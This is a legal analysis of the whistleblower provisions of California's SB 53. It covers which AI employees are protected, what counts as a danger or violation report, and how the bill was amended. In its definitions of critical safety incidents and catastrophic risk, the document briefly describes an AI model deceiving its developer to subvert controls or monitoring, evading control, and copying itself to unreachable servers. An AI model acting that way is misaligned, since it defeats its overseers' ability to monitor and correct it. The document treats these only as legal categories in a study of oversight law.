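# Whistleblower protection for reports of catastrophic AI risk under California's SB 53

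## What SB 53 requires and what California law protected before it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. Roughly, this is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act also protects certain employees from retaliation by their employer if they report such a danger or a violation of the Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

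The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put the companies' duties in the Business and Professions Code and the employees' protections in the Labor Code. California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to every industry and remains in force, but it does not cover most of what an employee of an AI company might want to report about catastrophic risk.

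### The gap in section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who discloses information to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a law or regulation. An employee who is mistaken about the violation can still be protected, but only if there is a law that the employer might reasonably seem to have broken. The section also forbids workplace rules that prevent such disclosures.

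The statute therefore covers a hazard only if a regulation does. This limit seldom matters in an industry with many safety rules, because a serious hazard usually breaks one of them. But few rules dealt with catastrophic AI risk before 2026, and in its analysis of an early version of SB 53, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote of a "regulatory vacuum" in the AI industry.

Suppose that in 2024 an engineer at a California AI company tested an unreleased model and found that it gave a novice usable help in producing a dangerous pathogen. Her managers decided to release it on schedule, she sent the test results to the state Attorney General, and the company dismissed her. Section 1102.5 would have given her no claim, because her report concerned a grave danger but no illegality. No statute required the company to run the test or hold back a model that failed it. The company might well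 have promised to do both. AI developers began publishing voluntary safety policies in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself a violation that section 1102.5 recognises.

Her lawyer would look for some other law that the company had broken. If the company had told investors that the model passed its safety tests, the results might reveal fraud, and section 1102.5 would then cover her report. But the protection would depend on that misstatement, so an otherwise identical company that had said nothing to investors could have dismissed her without breaching section 1102.5.

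*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, compares California's protections with New York's. New York's whistleblower law, which predates SB 53, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. It also covers contractors, whom section 1102.5 leaves out. LawAI considers both differences important for AI because companies often use contractors to test their models and new kinds of risk often fit no existing prohibition.

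Contracts widened the gap because section 1102.5 forbids gagging rules only where they block a report that the section protects. A confidentiality clause covering lawful but dangerous conduct therefore did not violate it. The organisations that sponsored SB 53 told the Senate committee that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to learn of a serious risk, and that company contracts might stop them from reporting it. Legislators, if not the sponsors, had a recent case in mind. In May 2024, OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign exit agreements, according to an article in Lawfare.

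### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after his earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, failed. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of SB 53 (2025), SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state oversight board. Employees could have reported noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. A developer whose model caused death or serious damage could have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

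Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider where a system was used. He wanted regulation based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to lay the groundwork. The group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

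The report favoured transparency and incident reporting and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, emphasised whistleblower protection. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* credits the report with shaping both the transparency and the whistleblower provisions of SB 53. The dates suggest a looser connection for the whistleblower provisions, which were already in the version of SB 53 dated 27 March 2025, the month in which the group released its draft and well before the final report.

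Besides protecting whistleblowers, that spring version did little except plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It covered all employees of a developer, which it defined as anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. An employee could report that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk", or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risk. Critical risk was an earlier version of catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The bill addressed the gap in section 1102.5 by protecting these two kinds of report directly. It did not prohibit the false statements or give developers any new safety duties.

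In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would now require the largest AI companies to make public disclosures, following the Working Group's recommendations. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have to publish safety protocols, publish a report with each new model and notify the Attorney General of serious incidents. The bill's whistleblower protection, which had covered reports of false statements, would now cover reports of any violation of these new duties. The United States Studies Centre reports that Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

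In early September, legislators eased the bill's requirements to meet opponents' objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the class of workers the bill protected, which Winshell (2025) sharply criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

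### What developers must do

The Act sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Some duties apply to all frontier developers, and others apply only to large ones.

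| Duty | Who bears it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Write, publish, implement and comply with protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk; review them at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | Publish before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
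| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it; where it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
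| Ban on false statements | All frontier developers, with a further ban for large ones | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. They include the capability thresholds at which it would regard a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used internally will circumvent the company's oversight. The Act lets the company decide its approach to each matter but requires it to comply with its own framework, so an employee can report a breach of that framework.

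A smaller frontier developer's transparency report need only include the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Either can publish this information in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to release with a model.

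Companies may redact these publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports and internal-use summaries that go to OES are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders see only part of what the Act requires companies to write down, so employees may be the only people outside management who can compare a company's published account with what the company knows.

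SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. LawAI describes this as a duty of large frontier developers, but the statute applies it to all frontier developers. Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

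Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties, and the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report violates the Act but faces no civil penalty under it.

### What employees may report

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, the core of the employee protections, covers two kinds of report. A danger report discloses that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A violation report discloses that the developer has broken the Act's duties. Either report is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or violation. The section applies to all frontier developers, so an employee can make a protected violation report about the skipped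 transparency report even though the state cannot fine the company for it.

SB 53 closes part of the old gap by making more conduct illegal. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of law, so it now covers reports that a published framework was ignored or a critical safety incident was concealed. The Act expressly preserves this protection, including for employees whom section 1107.1 does not cover. LawAI describes a tiered structure in which all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, and a smaller group, those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, is also protected when reporting dangers that break no law.

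Suppose the engineer from 2024 had made her discovery in 2026, at a large frontier developer. If the company's framework committed it to withholding a model with that test result, the release would violate the Act, and she could report the violation under section 1102.5 whatever her job. If the framework contained no such commitment, and the company had made its disclosures honestly and on time, the release might violate nothing in SB 53, because the Act does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. She would then depend on the danger report, which she could make only if her job put her in the smaller group and the danger met the demanding statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

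### Which companies the Act covers now

Section 1107.1 protects an employee only if the employer is a frontier developer, which is harder to establish than one might expect from a numerical threshold. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross it after its first training run. A company can also become a frontier developer before it has a finished model, because starting a training run of the required size is enough.

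The Act creates no register of covered companies, and the available counts are outside estimates. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. On 26 January 2026, LawAI named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. xAI may also qualify as large, because the revenue test includes the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

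Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives a longer list of five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It is a weak source on this point because the same passage states that no existing model meets the compute threshold, which would leave nobody covered. A newer estimate concerns Illinois's frontier AI law, which was signed in July 2026 and uses the same two thresholds. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that law probably covers only a handful of the largest developers, but does not name them.

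Only OpenAI can confidently be called a large frontier developer. xAI is a frontier developer and possibly a large one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are probably large frontier developers by now. The Carnegie Endowment expected the other major laboratories to cross the compute line soon after October 2025, and revenue is unlikely to disqualify any of these three. The only evidence for Microsoft is the Brookings list. Many companies that publish safety policies may fall outside the Act. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies, several times the number of frontier developers LawAI counted a month later.

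An employee who is wrong about whether the employer is a frontier developer could go unprotected. Read literally, section 1107.1 allows for a reasonable mistake about what the information discloses, but not about the employer's status. Someone at a company just under the compute threshold who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law is in the same position as the engineer in 2024, before SB 53.

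The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the Legislature should update the definitions that determine which developers are covered. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, still lists which companies the policy should apply to among the design choices California faces. One difficulty is that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold although United States government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

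## Which employees are protected

Only a "covered employee" of a frontier developer can make a protected danger report. Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing risk of critical safety incidents. The definition therefore excludes non-employees and employees without these responsibilities, however much they know about the danger.

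### The four critical safety incidents

In the text of section 1107 that FindLaw, a legal reference site, publishes, a critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
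- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An employee can qualify without having witnessed any of these events. The definition covers employees responsible for the risk of such events, so a researcher whose job is to prevent loss of control of a model qualifies even if no such loss has ever occurred.

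The Act contains a second list of critical safety incidents, in the Business and Professions Code, which determines what developers must report to OES. It is nearly identical to the Labor Code list. In the archived copy of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the second list includes theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also refers only to frontier models, whereas the Labor Code list refers to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size.

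If criminals steal a frontier developer's model and use it to take a few million dollars from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft to OES as a critical safety incident. But the theft is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code's definition, so an engineer responsible for preventing such thefts is a covered employee.

It is not clear whether the Legislature intended this difference. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its 11 September analysis of the bill, gives only the narrower list. It also notes that recent amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, so the wider wording in the Labor Code may be left over from an earlier draft. A company could argue that the wider wording was a mistake, but section 1107 has its own definitions, and a court would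 need a good reason to replace them with those of another code.

The wider wording leaves open whether the theft of weights is itself a loss of property. If it is, every theft of weights is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code. A company could argue that the theft must result in a loss, so it cannot be the loss itself, and that a developer still has its weights after someone copies them. A fall in the company's share price would not count as the loss, because the Act excludes loss of equity value from property damage.

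### The broad and narrow readings

LawAI describes two ways to read "responsible for". The broad reading covers anyone with any responsibility for information security, because keeping intruders out of the company's systems helps protect the model weights. LawAI thinks this could include a substantial percentage of a laboratory's staff. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those of its members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, but that the question is open and a court may have to decide it.

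The wording of the list favours the broad reading. The first incident on it is unauthorised access to weights, which security engineers are employed to prevent. The Act also requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, so it treats this work as part of managing catastrophic risk. The reference to property supports the broad reading too, because a company could hardly deny that its security engineers' work is connected with the risk of property loss. If only death and injury counted, the company could say that these engineers protect commercial secrets and have at most a remote connection with anyone's physical safety.

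The bill's history supports the narrow reading. The version of 27 March 2025, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), protected all of a developer's employees and its corporate officers, but only those contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the relevant risk. The final Act uses nearly the same phrase to limit which employees qualify, but replaces "involved with" with "responsible for". A company could argue that an employee who merely helps with safety work is involved with it but not responsible for it. It could add that section 1107.1 expressly mentions employees who are not covered employees, and that an AI company would have few of them if every indirect contribution to safety counted.

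The best reading probably lies between the two and depends on the work the company has given the employee. An engineer who controls access to the model weights is responsible for addressing the risk of their theft, whichever team she belongs to, but an engineer who maintains the payroll software is not, even if an intruder might get in through it. Job title and rank are not part of the test. Winshell, who reported on the law for the San Francisco Public Press, writes that the law excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, but a junior tester can qualify and a vice-president for sales probably cannot.

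A company's own documents will often be the best evidence of whether an employee is protected. A large frontier developer's framework must describe the company's governance practices and how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework gives one of these tasks to a team, the company will find it difficult to deny that the team's members are responsible for it.

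Section 1107.1 does not limit covered employees to reporting the risks they are responsible for, so a security engineer who learns that a model gives novices usable help with pathogens may report that too.

### Six hard cases

**A security engineer** who guards the servers that hold the weights qualifies under the broad and intermediate readings, but under the narrowest reading she qualifies only if the company has also put her on its catastrophic-risk team. Her case is strong because her job is to prevent the first incident on the list. A colleague who manages passwords for the whole company has a weaker case, which depends on whether those passwords also protect the weights.

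**An evaluation researcher** who tests models for dangerous capabilities qualifies on either reading. She is assessing the risk of a critical safety incident even if she only runs tests designed to elicit deception. A company might object that deception in such a test is not itself an incident, but the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model would deceive its developer outside it. A researcher who measures how well a model writes code or translates French would not normally qualify, but she might if the company uses her results to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold.

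A product manager may know about a danger without being able to make a protected report about it. If she schedules a model's release, receives the test results, and sees that her superiors have decided to ignore them, that knowledge does not make her responsible for the risk. She might be protected if her approval is part of the company's safety review, because she would then be helping to decide whether its safeguards are adequate.

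An in-house lawyer who drafts employment contracts does not qualify for protection. A lawyer on the committee that reviews safety assessments probably does. The case is less clear for a lawyer who advises only on whether to report an incident to OES, because that work deals with the consequences of an incident, although reporting it might help prevent another. Lawyers also have professional duties of confidentiality, and section 1107.1 does not specify how these duties fit with its protections.

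**A contract red-teamer**, hired from outside to attack a company's model and find weaknesses, does not qualify on either reading if he is really a contractor. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long-term contract could argue in court that he is actually an employee. Section 1107 leaves room for that argument because it does not define "employee". The company would reply that the Legislature deliberately removed contractors, but that does not settle whether this worker is one.

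A red-teamer who works for a specialist testing firm is an employee, but section 1107.1 does not apply to the firm because it is not a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 may protect him from dismissal by the firm if he reports that the developer whose model he tests has broken the law. It would not stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm.

**A former employee** has a good claim if she reported while still employed and the company then dismissed her. Her protection is less clear if she resigned before reporting, because section 1107 defines a covered employee as "an employee" with current responsibilities. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would expressly cover former employees and independent contractors, as Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

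The gap matters because some of the best-known AI whistleblowers spoke out after leaving. William Saunders resigned in February 2024 from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he later told a Senate committee that departing employees stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. A researcher in his old job would almost certainly be a covered employee today. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, forbids a developer from making a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so she could challenge an exit agreement she signed while still employed. If she signed nothing, resigned, and then reported a danger to the Attorney General, the company could argue that she was no longer a covered employee by then.

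### What everyone else may report

Employees who do not qualify for protection under section 1107.1 can still report violations of the Act under section 1102.5, a right that section 1107.1(j)(1) expressly preserves. For example, an accountant who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has published a false statement about its safety testing may report it to a government agency, and section 1102.5 forbids the company to punish her for doing so. Section 1107.1 does exclude many AI employees, and Luskin reads subdivision (j)(1) as an admission that SB 53 leaves them out. Luskin also finds the subdivision unclear, but its effect on violation reports is fairly plain.

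The provision also preserves the right to report violations of the Labor Code chapter. If a company fires a safety researcher for making a danger report, a colleague in marketing may report that retaliation as a violation of law. Even a covered employee would need section 1102.5 to report the retaliation, because a violation report under section 1107.1 concerns only the developer's duties in the Business and Professions Code.

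The table applies the two tiers of protection to the six cases. Every employee is protected when reporting a violation, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a danger. The table assumes that the report otherwise meets the statute's conditions.

| Person | Reports a danger that breaks no law | Reports a violation of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer who guards model weights | Protected on the broad reading, not on the narrowest | Protected |
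| Evaluation researcher who tests for catastrophic capabilities | Protected | Protected |
| Product manager with no part in safety decisions | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| In-house lawyer who advises on incident reporting | Uncertain | Protected by section 1102.5, subject to duties of confidentiality |
| Contract red-teamer | Not protected unless a court treats him as an employee | Not protected against the developer unless a court treats him as an employee |
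| Former employee who reports after leaving | Uncertain | Uncertain |

An employee in the lower tier can sometimes report a danger as a violation. The product manager could do this if releasing the model broke the company's framework, or if the company had told the public that the tests found nothing of concern.

Luskin also points to California's common-law claim for wrongful discharge, which an employee can bring when a dismissal violates public policy. She thinks it gives AI employees significant rights without the burdens of SB 53. It might help the product manager, who could cite the Legislature's finding in SB 53 that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care. The company would answer that the Act protects danger reports only when covered employees make them, so dismissing anyone else for such a report does not violate the policy behind it. Without a court decision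 on this question, the product manager would take a considerable risk by relying on the claim.

### The amendments of September 2025

The Legislature created the two tiers very late. LegiScan's bill history, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September and passed it on 12 September by 59 votes to 7. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version in May by 37 votes to 0, accepted the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8.

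The San Francisco Public Press found that changes to the bill between 2 and 5 September replaced dozens of lines and restricted access to the whistleblower protections. Earlier drafts had protected all employees, not just covered employees, as well as contractors and corporate officers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that outside red-teamers and auditors had lost protection as a result.

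Legislators had little opportunity to study the change. The committee said that the Assembly Judiciary Committee was responsible for the whistleblower section and had examined it thoroughly. But the Judiciary Committee voted on the bill on 1 July, two months before these amendments, and LegiScan's record shows no later hearing there. The analysis for the final Assembly vote, California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), listed the removal of contractors among the recent amendments. But its summary of the main provisions still used the spring version's language, which protected any "employee" who reported a "critical risk". A member who relied on that summary would not have learned that the bill now left out many of the developers' own employees.

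Legislators made the September amendments to meet opponents' objections, but it is unclear who asked for the narrower definition. Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the 5 September version unless it was amended further. They objected to a special whistleblower rule for one industry and argued that existing law already protected employees who reported violations connected with AI.

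The narrower definition of a whistleblower disappointed some early supporters of the bill. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that it threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. She argued that the broadest definition best protects both whistleblowers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency and oversight, had supported the early draft partly because of its broad whistleblower provisions. She objected that the final version protected only certain people in certain parts of a company.

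Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the protections unfairly against a company. Encode wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the laboratories' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes.

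The trade-secret argument is the weaker part of this defence. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to the press or competitors. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before sharing the reports with other parts of government. Any employee can already give a government agency much the same information when reporting a violation, so letting all employees make danger reports would add only a limited risk to trade secrets.

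Gandhi's concern about misuse is stronger. It is usually easier to establish whether a company has broken a rule than whether its model is dangerous, and an employee with a grievance might present an ordinary disagreement about risk as a catastrophic danger. LawAI also sees some advantage in the restriction, because the employees responsible for handling these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But this does not justify excluding contract red-teamers, who may understand a model's dangers better than most of the company's permanent staff. According to the San Francisco Public Press, federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and those industries have trade secrets too.

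### Whether protection begins only after harm

The San Francisco Public Press argues that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. It reports that the amendments protected whistleblowers for only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require injury or death to have already occurred. Its table comparing SB 53 with other laws lists employees who speak up before harm occurs as "Not protected".

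This misreads the list of four incidents, which helps define who is a covered employee but does not limit what that employee may report. A covered employee can report a danger posed by the developer's activities before anything has happened. The employee can also report a violation that has hurt no one, such as a company's failure to publish its framework. The newspaper's own table lists a violation of law among the things that employees may report under SB 53, which seems to contradict the entry "Not protected".

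When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who raised concerns before harm occurred, he said he thought it would be "before or after". He was right about covered employees who report a catastrophic danger. Luskin makes a mistake similar to the newspaper's when she treats the critical safety incidents as a requirement for whistleblower protection. She also lists only three of them, omitting the deception incident, the one that plainly requires no injury or damage.

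A narrower version of the criticism is valid. LawAI observes that SB 53 does not protect employees merely for warning that a critical safety incident might occur. Suppose a safety researcher fears that the company will lose control of a model that operates laboratory equipment, and that a technician could die. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, so the researcher cannot make a danger report. Unless the company has also broken one of its duties, she has no violation to report either. If the technician dies, the event becomes a critical safety incident, and the company must report it to OES. The researcher can report a violation of that duty only if the company fails to do so. For harms of this size, SB 53's protection may come too late to prevent the first injury.

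## Reporting a danger when no law has been broken

A danger report does not require a violation of law, but the danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk. The Act leaves "specific and substantial" undefined but defines catastrophic risk in detail, and a report can fail on any part of that definition. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, not proof.

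### The parts of a catastrophic risk

Under section 1107, as FindLaw publishes it, a catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material. It must come from a frontier developer's handling of a foundation model, whether the company is developing, storing, using or deploying it, and the company's activity must contribute materially to the harm. The harm itself must reach the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses, and it must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

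- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A bad test result makes a risk easier to foresee, so the company's own evaluations will often be an employee's best evidence.

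The reported danger can come from a model that is not on sale. A developer may create a catastrophic risk before any customer has used the model, for example by storing a dangerous model's weights on a poorly guarded server or by letting an unreleased model run the developer's computer systems.

The model also does not have to be the sole cause of the harm. A terrorist group that uses a model to solve a production problem still needs a laboratory, materials and people. The employee needs reason to believe that the model's help would matter, but the definition does not require that the attack would have failed without it.

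The casualty threshold is "more than 50", so exactly 50 deaths do not meet it. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 others does.

### Size without probability

The definition sets a figure for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose an evaluation researcher concludes that releasing a model would create a 2 per cent chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, which is 20 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed). A colleague concludes that releasing a different model would create a 90 per cent chance of an attack that kills 40 people, or 36 expected deaths. The colleague's danger is graver by this measure, but only the researcher's warning can concern a catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths are too few to meet the definition.

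| Chance of the attack | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Can it be a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Yes, if a 2% chance is material |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | No |
| 90% | 51 | 45.9 | Yes |
| 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 10 | Doubtful, because the chance may be too small to be material |

The better view is that materiality depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. The company could argue that a 2 per cent chance is immaterial because the attack will almost certainly not happen, but few people would board an aircraft with a 2 per cent chance of crashing.

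LawAI objects that the Act seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as not serious enough to report to the government. That is true of a harm that cannot exceed 49 deaths, such as an attack on a building that holds 49 people, but forecasts of harm seldom give a single number. If the colleague thinks the attack would probably kill about 40 people but has a one-in-ten chance of killing more than 50, that chance may itself be a catastrophic risk that she can report. Uncertainty about the death toll can therefore help an employee meet the threshold.

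### Property worth more than $1 billion

For the developers' duties, the Business and Professions Code defines property as tangible or intangible property. Section 1107 of the Labor Code borrows three other definitions from that code but not this one, so a company could argue, though weakly, that an employee may count only physical property. Under section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property or loss of it. Equity is intangible, so the Labor Code would hardly need that rule if intangible property did not count. The listed crimes also include theft by false pretense, a kind of fraud in which the thief usually takes money.

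The equity rule affects how an employee measures a harm. Without it, a product failure that took $1 billion off a company's market value might count as a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press says the rule prevents a whistleblower from suing to recover a fall in the share price. This is a misreading, because the Labor Code chapter mentions damage to property only in its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, not in its provisions on what an employee can win.

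Lost business is harder to classify. A cyberattack that closes a port for a week might cost shippers $2 billion without damaging anything. A company would say that the shippers lost income, not property. An employee reporting such a danger would do better to estimate the value of spoiled cargo, destroyed data and stolen money, although the total may be much less than $1 billion.

### One incident or many

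The Act does not define "incident". Deaths that occur months apart and in different countries can still arise from a single incident, such as one release of a pathogen that then spreads. The term is harder to apply when one model causes many separate harms. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times, and concludes that the risk might not be reportable.

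Fraud shows where the line between one incident and many might fall. Suppose a model, working without supervision, takes $15,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, or $1.5 billion in all. If it does this in one coordinated operation, an employee can reasonably call that a single incident. If hundreds of unconnected criminals each set up their own copy of the model, there are hundreds of incidents, each probably far below $1 billion. The employee could answer that all the thefts arise from the model's release, but the definition requires an incident that involves the model's conduct, and releasing a model is not conduct by the model.

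This requirement leaves out the small harms that a widely used model can do in a very large number of places, which its developer is well placed to notice.

### Human direction and accidents

LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, however large. The text supports this reading when the attacker supervises the model closely, choosing each target and approving each step. If such an attacker used a model to shut down a region's hospitals and 200 patients died, the attack would not count as unsupervised conduct, so the risk of it would not be a catastrophic risk unless the model had also evaded someone's control.

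LawAI's reading goes too far when an attacker names a target and then leaves the model to work alone for several days. The definition depends on whether a human meaningfully oversees, intervenes in or supervises the conduct, and someone can order an attack without doing any of these. A company could reply that choosing the target is a meaningful intervention. The California Legislature's findings at the start of the Act give the employee some support. They list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that may come from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and malicious use implies a human user.

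This difficulty does not arise with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because the definition covers a model that helps a person make or release one. But the help must be "expert-level", which the Act does not define. A company might argue that simple instructions for a beginner are not expert-level. An employee would answer that the phrase describes the quality of the help, so advice that lets a beginner do an expert's work qualifies. Conventional explosives fall outside this part of the definition, even if a bomb built from a model's instructions would kill hundreds.

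The definition also excludes many accidents. Luskin asked whether it would apply to human error or a design vulnerability, and the answer depends on what the model does. Suppose a hospital network uses a model to calculate drug doses, and a fault in the model causes it to give 60 patients a fatal dose on the same night. The model has not helped to make a weapon or evaded anyone's control. It has acted without supervision, but a mistake is not ordinarily murder, which requires an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. A warning from a safety researcher who foresaw the fault would probably not qualify as a danger report, although more than 50 people could die in one incident.

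A model evades control if, for example, it copies itself to servers that its developer cannot reach. This part of the definition requires no crime and does not mention human supervision. An employee must still link the escape to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which may be difficult if tests show that the model can escape but not what it would do afterwards.

### The three exclusions

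A risk does not count if it comes from information that a model outputs and that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company may argue that its model only repeats published scientific papers. The employee's answer will depend on the form in which the information is public. If the facts are scattered over 50 papers and the model combines them into a working procedure, corrects the user's errors and suggests substitutes for materials the user cannot buy, no public source offers anything substantially similar. A test that compares beginners who use the model with beginners who use only a search engine would be strong evidence for whichever side the results favor.

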